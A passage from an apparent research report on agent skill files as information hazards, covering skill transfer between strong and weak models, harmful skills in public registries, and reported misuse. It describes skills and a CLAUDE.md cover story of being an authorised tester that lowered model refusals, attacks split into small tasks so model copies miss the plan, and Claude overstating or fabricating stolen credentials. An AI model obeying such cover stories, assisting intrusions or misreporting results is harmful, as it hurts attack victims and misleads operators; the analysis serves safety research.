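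Odell's test therefore needs a further condition based on whether a model could have written the skill without first trying the task. If it could, the file probably adds little for a user of that model beyond an occasional useful reminder. Otherwise, the file may contain information that wasn't in any model's training data.

The information in these skills can be modest. Huang and colleagues found that skills gave GPT-5.4 no new ability on spreadsheets, and mostly made it choose a reliable method more often. In SkillOpt, a single accepted edit accounted for the whole 39-point gain on office documents. But most of the difficulty of a hard procedure can be in learning which of several familiar methods works. This was part of Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article.

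### The price of a notebook

People have long written down what they learned by trial and error in documents such as troubleshooting guides. A skill distilled from a model's attempts contains the same kind of information.

The cost of producing the notes has changed much more. Yan and colleagues' agent used about 749,000 tokens and 39 minutes to create the skills for one task. The whole run of 84 tasks cost roughly $1,800, or about $21 a task, including five test runs for each. SkillOpt uses between 20.8 million and 213.8 million tokens per skill. Yang and colleagues don't give a price, but at the average rate in Yan and colleagues' estimate, each skill would cost very roughly $400 to $4,000. Even $4,000 is much less than the cost of employing an expert for several months.

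The finished files are between 379 and 1,995 tokens long. The spreadsheet skill took 21.4 million tokens of trial and editing to produce and is about three pages long. Anyone with a copy benefits from that search without repeating it, as with any published research.

A person can also now produce a skill without understanding its subject. Someone who runs a loop like SkillOpt's needs only a set of practice tasks and a program to mark them, and may never read the result. People who wrote earlier manuals had to know what they were writing. A chemist who fills a notebook, for example, learns what the procedure does along the way and can decide to keep it private.

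The number of skills in circulation is a poor measure of how many record useful experience. Li and colleagues' collection of public skills grew from 37,000 in January 2026 to about two million, with 33,692 additions found on a single day in April. Such counts include copies that appear in more than one source. The average skill scored 6.2 out of 12 for quality, and about 60% of those they could download consisted of a single file. Odell found a library that advertised more than 1,000 skills but contained about a tenth of that number. Generating a skill from one prompt takes almost no effort, so most model-written skills in public collections are probably untested, and untested skills add the least.

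Tested skills will be cheapest to produce where a computer can run the trials and mark the results. Breaking into software is one such case, since a program can check whether an exploit works. Anthropic's researchers used this kind of check when they tested models on recently patched flaws. A physical laboratory procedure uses up materials and time at every attempt, so a model can't run through thousands of failures for a few hundred dollars.

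## Skills from strong models used by weaker ones

A copied skill is of little use unless the model that loads it can follow it, and that model may be much weaker than the one whose trials produced the skill. A developer can train its strongest model to refuse dangerous requests, or close the accounts of people who make them, but it can do neither with an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. If a text file could give that model a strong model's capability, restricting the strong model would achieve much less.

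### Steps that a weaker model leaves out

Lan and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University compared how a strong and a weak model attempt the same task with the same skill. For spreadsheets, they used Anthropic's XLSX skill, which requires an agent to recalculate the workbook with a script and fix any errors.

After running the script, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 typically reopened the saved file to look at the cells it had changed. The much weaker gpt-4.1-mini often stopped once the script reported no errors. In one run, the workbook contained no formulas, so the script had nothing to check. In another, the agent looked at row 4 when the answers belonged in row 3, and accepted what it found.

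Their method, which they call Skill Transfer, uses such comparisons to rewrite the skill for a particular weak model:

1. The strong model attempts 20 practice tasks with the original skill, up to five times each. The software keeps only the tasks it solves.
2. The weak model attempts the same tasks with the current version of the skill.
3. A language model turns each pair of runs into two lists of steps. It gives every step one of six general roles, such as preparation or checking, and a more specific name.
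4. A language model compares the lists, looking for steps that the weak model missed, did badly, did in the wrong order or shouldn't have taken. It also notes any skill that the weak model failed to open. It then groups the problems that recur and drafts a remedy for each.
5. A language model edits the skill, and the weak model tries again.

After at most six rounds, the software picks the version that scored best on 30 other tasks. The weak model's parameters never change, so Lan and colleagues describe the method as a kind of distillation without training. (Distillation normally means training a small model on a larger one's output.)

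They also measure how far apart two runs are. The measure lines up the two lists of steps in order and charges nothing for a pair that matches in both role and name. A pair costs 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the name matches and 1 if neither does. Each step left without a partner costs 1. The distance is then:

distance = cost of the cheapest alignment ÷ total number of steps in both runs

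Two identical procedures have a distance of 0. Two five-step runs whose lowest possible alignment penalty is 4 have a distance of 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4.

### How much of the gap closes

On 200 spreadsheet tasks, gpt-4.1-mini succeeded 15.5% of the time with no skill, 25.5% with Anthropic's original and 48.5% with the adapted version. With the original skill, gpt-5.4 scored 67.5%. The weak model had therefore been 42 points behind, and adapting the skill recovered 23 of them:

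(48.5 − 25.5) ÷ (67.5 − 25.5) = 23 ÷ 42 ≈ 55%

Lan and colleagues tested eight combinations of weak model and task, including data analysis and questions about old US Treasury bulletins, which this report calls office documents. No other combination gained as many points, although gpt-5.4-mini closed all of a much smaller gap on data analysis. The strong model was gpt-5.4 for the two OpenAI models and Qwen3.5-122B for the two small Qwen models.

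| Tasks | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill | Strong model with original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | gpt-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% |
| Spreadsheets | gpt-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 59.5% |
| Office documents | gpt-4.1-mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% |
| Office documents | gpt-5.4-mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% | 57.1% |
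| Data analysis | gpt-4.1-mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Data analysis | gpt-5.4-mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Data analysis | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 74.0% |

In six of the eight settings, the weak model did worse with the original skill from a strong model's library than with no skill.

The adapted skills beat having no skill in every setting, but outside the first row the gain was at most nine points. On office documents, gpt-4.1-mini's improvement was one extra correct answer out of 70. The gains of about four points on spreadsheets could also be chance, since a score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points.

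Some of the advice in the adapted skills probably suits the benchmark better than real work. The version for gpt-5.4-mini includes formulas for particular kinds of schedule and a warning not to overwrite sheets with names like "Desired Results". But the skills also helped on tasks they weren't adapted to. On 250 table questions from a different set, gpt-4.1-mini scored 69.2% with its adapted spreadsheet skill and 44.4% with the original.

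Skill Transfer needs a strong model that has already solved some of the tasks, because its successful runs show what the weak model is missing. EvoSkill, a rival method, edits a skill using only the weak model's own failures. With EvoSkill, gpt-4.1-mini scored 36.5% on spreadsheets, 12 points lower than with Skill Transfer. In the other settings, the two methods differed by zero to nine points. The strong model's runs seem to help, but a weak model can get part of the gain without them.

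### The strong model gains too

The 55% figure comes from comparing the weak model's new score with the strong model's old one. When Lan and colleagues gave gpt-5.4 the skill adapted for gpt-4.1-mini, its score also rose, from 67.5% to 76.5%. With both models using the adapted skill, the gap between them was 28 points, a third smaller than before.

gpt-5.4-mini fell further behind gpt-5.4 on spreadsheets, from 11 points with no skill to 30 points when both used the skill adapted for gpt-5.4-mini. That skill raised gpt-5.4-mini's score by 3.5 points and gpt-5.4's by 22.3. Lan and colleagues suggest that gpt-5.4 had been taking some of the unwritten steps inconsistently, and took them more reliably once they were in the file.

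Following the strong model's procedure more closely also didn't guarantee a better result. Anthropic's original skill reduced the distance between gpt-5.4-mini's spreadsheet runs and gpt-5.4's from 0.227 to 0.111, but the smaller model's success rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. The same thing happened on office documents. The distance depends on which steps a model takes and in what order, and a model can choose the right step but carry it out incorrectly, as gpt-4.1-mini did when it checked the wrong row.

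### Skills from small models

Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) found in *WikiSkill* that the best skills did not always come from the strongest models, and that a small model's skills could help a larger one. This suggests that skills do more than carry capability from one model to another. The researchers' system develops skills from a model's attempts at tasks and keeps a permanent wiki of what went wrong and which remedies failed. They then put the text of the finished skills in other models' prompts.

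Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest model tested, raised Gemma-4-31B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.9% to 73.1%. Gemma's own skills raised it to only 56.7%. On simulated household chores, the small model's skills raised Gemma's score from 50.4% to 66.9%.

The skills could also make a model perform much worse. On spreadsheet tasks, Qwen-3.5-4B's skills cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. Tang and colleagues traced the drop to workarounds that had helped the small model avoid errors, such as writing Python commands on a single line. These kept Gemini from writing one script for the whole task, and the skills' many small diagnostic steps could use up its tool calls before it finished.

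Skills from a larger model did help smaller ones on spreadsheets, although the larger model gained most:

| Model using the skill | No skill | Its own skill | Skill from Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 33.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |

The smallest model more than doubled its score when it used the 27B model's skill, and it scored higher with that skill than with its own. But its gap behind the 27B model grew from 26 points when neither had a skill to 49 points when both used the same skill.

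Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering a useful procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities. In their clearest example, a skill that Qwen-3.5-4B developed for office documents lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model had worked out a good method for searching long documents but could not follow it.

A broader test of transfer gave mixed results. In *SKILLGEN*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models each write a skill for each of four benchmarks, then gave every skill to the other five models, for 120 pairings. The receiving model's score stayed the same or rose in 70% of pairings, and rose by more than five points in 42%.

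The 70% is a generous measure of success. Ma and colleagues test each new skill on practice tasks and, if it doesn't help, replace it with an empty one. They included these empty skills in the transfer test, where they could neither raise nor lower scores. Even with that filter, 30% of the pairings lowered the score of the model using the skill. The best skills again didn't always come from the strongest models. For household chores, the best skills on average came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

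### What a retention rate leaves out

*SKILLADAM* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and Tencent, describes another way of refining skills through trials. The researchers tested skills developed with GPT-5.5, unchanged, on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. They report a retention rate, which is the small model's score divided by the large model's score when both use the same skill.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5, no skill | GPT-5.5, with skill | GPT-5.4-mini, no skill | GPT-5.4-mini, with skill | Retention |
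|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 77.7% | 87.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 90.2% |
| Scanned documents | 78.8% | 92.3% | 71.4% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 41.8% | 81.1% | 36.1% | 65.0% | 80.1% |
| Household chores | 83.6% | 89.6% | 73.1% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Mathematics | 37.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% | 33.1% | 48.9% |
| Office documents | 33.1% | 72.1% | 22.1% | 55.8% | 77.4% |
| Average | 58.8% | 81.7% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 81.3% |

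A high retention rate doesn't show that the skill helped much. On search questions the rate is 90%, but GPT-5.4-mini was already almost as good as GPT-5.5 without the skill, which added only three points. On mathematics the rate is 49%, even though GPT-5.4-mini's score more than doubled with the skill.

The skills in *SKILLADAM* added 23 points to GPT-5.5's average and 19 to GPT-5.4-mini's, so most of the benefit carried over without any adaptation. Lan and colleagues got much worse results from unadapted skills. One likely reason is that *SKILLADAM*'s skills had been through many rounds of testing on the same kind of task, whereas Lan and colleagues began with general skills from public sources. GPT-5.4-mini is also more capable than most of the weak models in their study. Testing doesn't guarantee that a skill will help a weaker model, though. A household-chores skill that SkillOpt had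 developed with GPT-5.5 lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 73.1% to 66.4%.

With these skills, GPT-5.4-mini outscored GPT-5.5 without them, 67.8% to 58.8%. Similarly, Tang and colleagues report that Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 47.4% with its own skills, while the 27B model averaged 39.4% with none. These results don't show that a file can replace a better model, because the owner of the better model can load a skill too. In the *SKILLADAM* test, the gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 14 once both had one.

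### An open-weight model at the top of the table

An open-weight model outscored several leading closed ones on a test that supplied them with skills. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* leaderboard (2026), updated on 19 November, covers 36 combinations of model and harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 69.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 62.2% in the same harness, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6%. DeepSeek's model cost 9 cents a task, compared with $2.54 for GPT-5.5 and $4.52 for Fable 5.1.

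Evidently this cheap model, which anyone can download, can use expert instructions. The result doesn't show a strong model teaching a weak one, because the skills in this benchmark are curated. It is harder to tell how much the instructions contributed. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the benchmark's June release, mainly measures skill lift, which is a model's gain over its own score without skills. Vals AI publishes the lift for ten models, but not for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.5 or Fable 5.1.

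Li and colleagues published no-skill scores for some leading models in June. The table shows them alongside the November results. All the scores come from the same harness, OpenHands. For Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3, the no-skill score is the published score minus the published lift.

| Test | Model | No skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, June | GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
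| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| | GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| Vals AI, November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 69.8% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.9% | 65.9% |
| | GPT-5.5 | – | 62.2% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 61.6% |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 26.1% | 51.5% |

The two tests don't match exactly. GPT-5.5 with skills scored five points lower in November than in June, and Opus 4.8 scored five points higher, so small differences between the two halves of the table mean little.

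DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was probably a strong model even without skills. Vals AI lists ten score gains from skills in descending order, from 25.4 points to 17.6. If these are the ten largest, V4.1 Flash, the leader, gained at most 17.6 points and its no-skill score was at least 52%, about what GPT-5.5 scored in June. The skill files also can't account for V4.1 Flash's 19-point lead over its predecessor, DeepSeek's July version of V4 Flash, which scored 50.7% on the November board with the same skills available.

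Among the 15 models that Li and colleagues ran in OpenHands, those with middling scores gained most from skills. The three that scored below 25% without skills gained 13 points on average, the eight between 26% and 34% gained 19, and the four above 40% gained 11. The pattern is loose, and the lowest group's average depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gained only four points. Still, it makes sense that very weak models can't follow the instructions and very strong ones need fewer of them.

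### Missing steps and missing ability

These results are consistent with each other if a skill can supply steps that a model could take but otherwise wouldn't, but can't give it the ability to take them. Lan and colleagues draw the same distinction. They found that making a missing step explicit largely fixes procedural failures, while failures caused by a lack of capability are hard to fix by editing the skill.

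In the spreadsheet example, gpt-4.1-mini was mostly missing steps. It could open a workbook and read a cell, so it was able to check its own output, but it needed to be told to do so and which cells to look at. Fort's small models had similar help when they recognised flaws in isolated code, because somebody else had already searched for the relevant code.

Weaker models may lack the ability to follow a skill, and questions about office documents are a good example. The model has to find the right table in a long, messy text and then calculate a number. Even after the skill was adapted, gpt-4.1-mini scored almost 40 points below gpt-5.4. In *WikiSkill*, Qwen-3.5-4B did worse with the 27B model's skill (25.4%) than with none (30.2%). Tang and colleagues found that small models lost track of detailed search instructions in long documents and went back to reading in their usual way, even though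 the steps were in the prompt.

A weaker model can also lack the knowledge it needs to use a skill. In chemistry tests by Ma and colleagues, skills raised scores for predicting reaction yields by an average of 16 points across six models. Only a few models improved at predicting the properties of molecules, which Ma and colleagues describe as more dependent on knowledge. A file can state particular facts, but it would have to be enormous to replace a general knowledge of chemistry.

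All of these tasks were benign, and none of the studies tested a procedure that a model might refuse to carry out. The closest were seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, on which curated skills raised the average score across all models from 29.5% to 48.4%. Compared with office work, dangerous work could depend more on knowing the steps or more on having the ability to carry them out, and this may vary by procedure.

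In Anthropic's tests on recently patched flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger most of the Windows flaws but, unlike Mythos Preview, turned none of them into a working exploit. If Opus 4.8 gave up too early or tried methods in a bad order, a skill distilled from Mythos Preview's successful runs might be enough for it to succeed. If it couldn't do the reasoning that turns a crash into control of the machine, general advice from a stronger model would help little. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

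### The same limit in a manual

Manuals for people have the same limit. An expert writing for beginners has to remember to include what experts do without thinking. A beginner who gets that advice will make fewer mistakes, but it won't make up for being unable to do the arithmetic or losing track halfway down a page of instructions. Lan and colleagues' adapted skills are ordinary prose and read much like the notes of a patient teacher who has watched a student fail.

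The experiments also give little reason to think the skill format itself helps. Tang and colleagues put the whole text of each skill in the prompt, and *SKILLADAM* used the same method. None of the transfer studies included a plain document for comparison, so they measure only how much the information helps a weaker model.

A script can get around the limit by doing a step that the model might be unable to do itself. When Ma and colleagues removed the scripts and reference files from their skills for predicting chemical yields, the skills helped less.

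So the claim that exported skills spread capability holds only in a weaker form. A skill file doesn't turn a weak model into a strong one, and may well make it worse. But it can pass on part of what a strong model found out, and the recipient can use it without access to the strong model. The hazard depends on whether the weaker model can now complete a dangerous task that it previously couldn't, even if the strong model would gain more from the same file. An improvement from 15.5% to 48.5% might be enough if the user can keep trying until the model succeeds.

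Adapting instructions to their reader is also much more practical when the reader is a model. People misunderstand a manual in different ways, so its author has to write for an imagined average reader. Every copy of an open-weight model has the same parameters and tends to leave out the same steps, so adapting a skill to one copy adapts it for everyone who runs that model. Lan and colleagues' method did this with 20 practice tasks and no human editor.

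The need for successful runs gives the developer of a strong model some control. If the model reliably refuses a dangerous task, it produces no runs for anyone to learn from, although a weak model's own failures may still be of some use. The developer loses that control once somebody exports a skill based on successful runs. A skill that today's open-weight models are too weak to follow may also become useful, unchanged, when a better open-weight model comes out, and so may a printed manual that the new model can read.

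## Harmful skills in public registries, and an attack run from an instruction file

In the transfer experiments, the tasks were harmless and the researchers gave each model its skill. Someone who wants to misuse an agent has to write or find a suitable skill. The obvious place to look is a skill registry, a public site where people can search for and install skills, and almost anyone can publish them.

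### Malicious skills and harmful skills

Most security research on registries is about malicious skills, which attack the person who installs them. A malicious skill might be advertised as a way to summarise spreadsheets but secretly send the user's passwords to a stranger. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that the attack can be in a script or in the written instructions that the agent follows.

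A harmful skill does what its description promises, and the person who installs it uses it to attack somebody else, such as the target of a fraud. This differs from a malicious skill, whose victim is the person who installs it.

The reported share of malicious skills varies widely. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), they confirmed from the skills' behaviour that 157 (about 0.2%) were malicious. Zhang and colleagues cite another count of 620 among 150,108 skills (0.4%). *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that the security firm Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%) on ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw. The total later rose to 824 as the registry grew. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) reports that the available safety labels marked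 more than 30% of 26,502 ClawHub skills as suspicious or malicious.

These figures come from different registries and use different standards of proof, and a warning label is much weaker evidence than seeing a skill misbehave. None of them measures how many skills would help someone hurt a third party, which is what matters for an information hazard.

### How many skills are harmful

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *HARMFULSKILLBENCH* (2026), made the first large count of harmful skills. The researchers, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, collected 98,440 skills from ClawHub and Skills.Rest up to March 2026. (The total is close to that of the January study by coincidence.)

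They called a skill harmful if its intended use breaks AI companies' usage policies, and they combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies into 21 categories. Fourteen cover prohibited uses, such as cyber attacks, fraud and weapons development. The other seven cover high-risk work, mostly in professional fields like law, medicine and finance. AI companies allow their models to help with this work if a qualified person reviews the output and users know that AI was involved. A skill for such work counted as harmful if it included neither safeguard.

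GPT-5.4-Mini then scored every skill three times in each category, from 0 to 1, using only the skill's name, description and section headings. The researchers flagged a skill if its average score in any category was above 0.60.

| | ClawHub | Skills.Rest | Both registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills collected | 26,629 | 71,811 | 98,440 |
| Flagged for prohibited use | 1,607 | 1,568 | 3,175 |
| Flagged for high-risk use | 748 | 935 | 1,683 |
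| All flagged skills | 2,355 | 2,503 | 4,858 |
| Flagged share | 8.84% | 3.49% | 4.93% |

The largest categories were cyber attacks (1,134 skills), privacy violations (962), fraud and scams (926), financial advice (865) and platform abuse (732), which means breaking other websites' rules. A skill can belong to more than one category. The categories that worry people most were nearly empty, with 24 skills for weapons development and 10 for attacks on critical infrastructure.

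The headline figure of almost 5% needs a lot of qualification. It includes the 1,683 high-risk skills, which give professional advice without human review or a notice that AI was involved, and it falls to 3.2% without them. One of these skills calculates an intensive-care patient's risk of death with a standard clinical scoring system. Jiang and colleagues describe it as professionally written and clinically grounded, and flagged it because an agent could use it without a clinician. Using it that way may be bad medical practice, but the same scoring system in a textbook would alarm nobody.

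The classifier also made mistakes. Two researchers read 500 skills to check it and found that 74% of those above the threshold were harmful by the study's definition. This rate may not apply to all 4,858 flagged skills, because the sample contained equal numbers from each band of scores between 0.50 and 1, whereas the flagged skills could be mostly borderline. The published figures imply that about half of the sampled skills scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 were harmful, compared with 96% of those above 0.95.

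The threshold also excluded some harmful skills. About a quarter of the sampled skills that scored just below it, between 0.50 and 0.60, were harmful, and nobody checked any that scored lower. There are therefore probably thousands of skills for prohibited uses, but 3,175 is only a rough estimate.

A skill can have a prohibited purpose without being unusual or effective. One flagged skill gives commands for well-known password-cracking programs that security testers also use, so GitHub's policy on dual-use research would probably allow it. Jiang and colleagues judged what the skills were for but did not test whether they work. Many may not work, since Zhang and colleagues found many defects in public skills generally. They also cite a study in which over 60% of the main text in public skills contained nothing an agent could act on.

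Downloads are the only evidence of demand, and only ClawHub's figures were available. The median harmful skill had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills. The mean was lower for harmful skills (648 versus 832) because a few harmless tools are extremely popular. Of the harmful skills, 2.2% had no downloads, compared with 12.6% of the rest.

Harmful skills seem to get about as many downloads as other skills. Jiang and colleagues conclude that policy-violating tools attract users more, but the difference between the medians, though statistically clear, is small and isn't adjusted for how long each skill had been online. Some of the downloads may also have come from automated scanners or researchers. Download counts are weak evidence of how often anyone uses these skills to do harm.

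### What a harmful skill does to an agent's answers

In the second half of the study, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a harmful skill changes how a model responds to a harmful task. They used 200 skills, up to ten per category, and six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

The researchers took 138 of the skills from the registries and wrote the other 62 because some categories had too few real examples. They wrote nine of the ten weapons skills and all ten election interference skills. Someone searching these two registries in March 2026 for the most dangerous kinds of procedure would therefore have found very little.

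A model graded each answer. For prohibited uses, the harm score was:

harm score = (1 − refusal) × (harmfulness − 1) ÷ 4

Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and harmfulness is a rating from 1 to 5. The score is therefore 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 for the most harmful answer. For high-risk uses, the score fell by half if the answer recommended human review or disclosed the use of AI, and to zero if it did both. The grader's ratings of 99 answers correlated closely (0.92) with those of two researchers.

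These are the averages for the six models on the same tasks, with and without a skill:

| Tasks | Refusals, no skill | Refusals, with skill | Harm score, no skill | Harm score, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | 91.3% | 65.0% | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| High-risk use | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| All | 59.6% | 42.4% | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Nearly all of the increase on prohibited tasks came from models refusing less often. Dividing the harm score by the share of answers that weren't refusals gives the average harm of the answers that models did provide:

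- without a skill: 0.08 ÷ 0.087 ≈ 0.92
- with a skill: 0.34 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.97

Once a model agreed to help, its answer scored close to the maximum of 1 with or without the skill. The skills mainly made the models more willing to help. There is little sign that they made the models better informed, though the cap on the scale could hide some improvement. This fits the claim that agents may treat a skill's text as orders, which is the part of the danger that Bostrom's definition of information hazards leaves out.

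On prohibited tasks, GPT-4o's harm score rose from 0.15 to 0.73, while GPT-5.4-Mini's rose from 0.00 to 0.01. How much a skill weakens refusals evidently depends on the model, and at least one small, cheap model was almost completely resistant.

The experiment never gave the models the same text as an ordinary document, which is an important gap for assessing the document view. The rise from 0.27 to 0.47 is the difference between having a skill and having nothing, so it can't show that the skill format caused the rise. A manual page with the same content might have had the same effect.

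Jiang and colleagues suggest that models have learned to refuse dangerous requests from users but do not apply the same caution to an installed skill. If they are right, models may also lack that caution with any other file an agent opens while working. Someone could easily test this by saving each skill's text as a plain file and repeating the experiment.

The scores also measure only what the models planned. The researchers left out the scripts that came with the skills, and no agent carried out a plan. A grader can tell whether a plan looks dangerous, but a plan that does may still fail. For cyber attacks, whether a plan works could depend on the missing scripts.

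### What registries screen for

Both registries say they screen skills. ClawHub scans them with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and with OpenClaw's own security software. It shows warnings on suspicious skills and blocks downloads of those it flagged. Skills.Rest says it uses automated scans and manual review, and may remove skills.

Jiang and colleagues argue that this screening targets the wrong problem if the concern is misuse. The scanners check for threats such as malware, dangerous links and hidden instructions. A well-made harmful skill contains none of these, because it isn't designed to attack the person who installs it. It can pass every security check even when its description openly states its purpose.

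Even for malicious skills, the scanners often contradict one another, which is the subject of *ClawHub Security Signals*.

ClawHub's rate of harmful skills was 2.5 times that of Skills.Rest. Skills.Rest had three quarters of the skills for cyber attacks, while ClawHub had more of those for privacy violations, fraud and platform abuse. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the design of the two sites, but they did not test this, and the classifier's errors might also differ between registries.

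They recommend that registries check what a skill is for as well as whether it is safe to install. For the most sensitive categories, such as weapons, they suggest verifying publishers' identities and having an expert review each skill before it is listed. These categories contain so few skills that expert review would be affordable if the registry could identify them. Monitoring prolific publishers would catch only some of the flagged skills. On ClawHub, 1,626 accounts published the 2,355 flagged skills, and the most active tenth of these accounts published a third of them. Flagged skills were more concentrated on Skills.Rest, where one account published 82.

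The researchers reported their findings to both registries, and some of the skills then disappeared. Removing a skill from a registry makes it harder to find but doesn't delete copies stored elsewhere. Skills.Rest typically links to files on GitHub, which has its own rules, and by March the median flagged skill on ClawHub had been downloaded 261 times.

Jiang and colleagues review every request for access to their collection of 200 harmful skills and allow only research use. Approved researchers get the SKILL.md files but not the scripts, and the skills the team wrote contain no code. The paper leaves out the names of real skills and blacks out attack details in its examples.

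More than two thirds of these skills came from public sites, so secrecy can't have been the only purpose. A checked and sorted collection would save an attacker the search, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The team also treated the scripts as riskier than the prose. None of this required a new theory of skills, since careful researchers handle other dangerous documents in much the same way. The sceptic could cite the release as an example of existing practice working.

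### An extortion campaign with standing instructions

Evidence of real misuse comes mostly from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, two months before skills launched, describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and some demands were higher.

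The operator had written standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code keeps in context as background for everything it does. This file is even plainer than a skill, because it needs no description to trigger it.

The file contained a false cover story that the operator was an authorised security tester. It also set out the operator's preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a checklist for each new network. According to Anthropic, this let the agent work consistently across victims while adapting to their different systems.

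Anthropic called the file "simply a preferential guide" and did not think it was the main source of the agent's ability. Claude decided how to get into networks and which data to take. It also studied the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote threats tailored to each organisation.

Nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without the file. The operator could have typed the same instructions at the start of each session, so the file may have saved time more than it added ability. The cover story, a false claim of permission, could have mattered more than the methods, because it may have helped to overcome Claude's training to refuse this kind of work. But the operator could have typed the cover story as well.

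A gang could have given the same pages to a new recruit, but the recruit would have needed to know how to break into a network and would have had to do it 17 times. In this campaign, Claude supplied the competence and most of the labour. The case is strong evidence that a manual combined with an able agent is dangerous, but it does not support the claim that a skill is worse than a manual.

### An espionage campaign with custom software

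Three months later, Anthropic reported a more elaborate operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The group built software around Claude Code instead of relying on an instruction file. The software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the model, none of which saw the whole plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

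| | Extortion, reported August 2025 | Espionage, reported November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A criminal | A state-sponsored group |
| Organisations | At least 17 potentially affected | About 30 targeted, a handful breached |
| What the operator added | A standing instruction file | Custom software to coordinate the agents |
| What the model did | Chose methods and data, set ransoms, wrote threats | 80–90% of the tactical work |

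The two campaigns had different aims and targets, so their results don't show whether software works better than a text file. In both, the operators claimed to be doing legitimate security testing, and a capable commercial model carried out most of the operation. The espionage group mainly used ordinary open-source testing tools and focused its own programming on connecting them.

Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. An instruction file or skill can include a step for verifying findings. The experiments on spreadsheets suggest this would help, but Anthropic did not report whether the group tried it.

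During the campaign, Claude also kept written records of what it found, which techniques it used and how far each attack got, so that one operator could take over from another. In either case, these records come closest to a procedure that a model wrote from its own experience, but they seem to have stayed within the group.

### Skills in attacks during 2026

By 2026 attackers were using skills, though there is still little evidence of skills passing between strangers. The closest case is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), which reports attackers experimenting with a skill that anyone could download from GitHub. The skill condenses more than 85,000 reports of real software flaws that the Chinese bug bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016.

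Google Threat Intelligence Group expects such a skill to help because it steers the model to look for mistakes in a program's logic that it might otherwise not prioritise. That would make it an attention hazard, built from cases at least a decade old. But the analysts gave no measurements of its effect and did not link it to any attack on a real organisation. They also did not compare it with the same reports in a searchable archive, which might have worked about as well.

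Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists skills that attackers had developed. In one case, a Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. Automated workflows ran its phishing, and the person in charge stepped in mainly to edit the skills behind those workflows. In another, Chinese-speaking operators used a purpose-built skill to prepare software for their search for unknown flaws.

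These skills were evidently useful to their makers. The Russian operator could improve a whole workflow by editing a few instructions. But Anthropic describes the skills as the attackers' own tools and gives no indication that anyone else had obtained them.

The same report describes political influence campaigns that came closer to sharing. Operators reused files of propaganda doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and kept shared files of approved sources and rules for avoiding detection, so the people producing the content didn't need to coordinate or even know each other. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method. This is good evidence that instruction files are easy to reuse, though most of the campaigns' content reached few real people.

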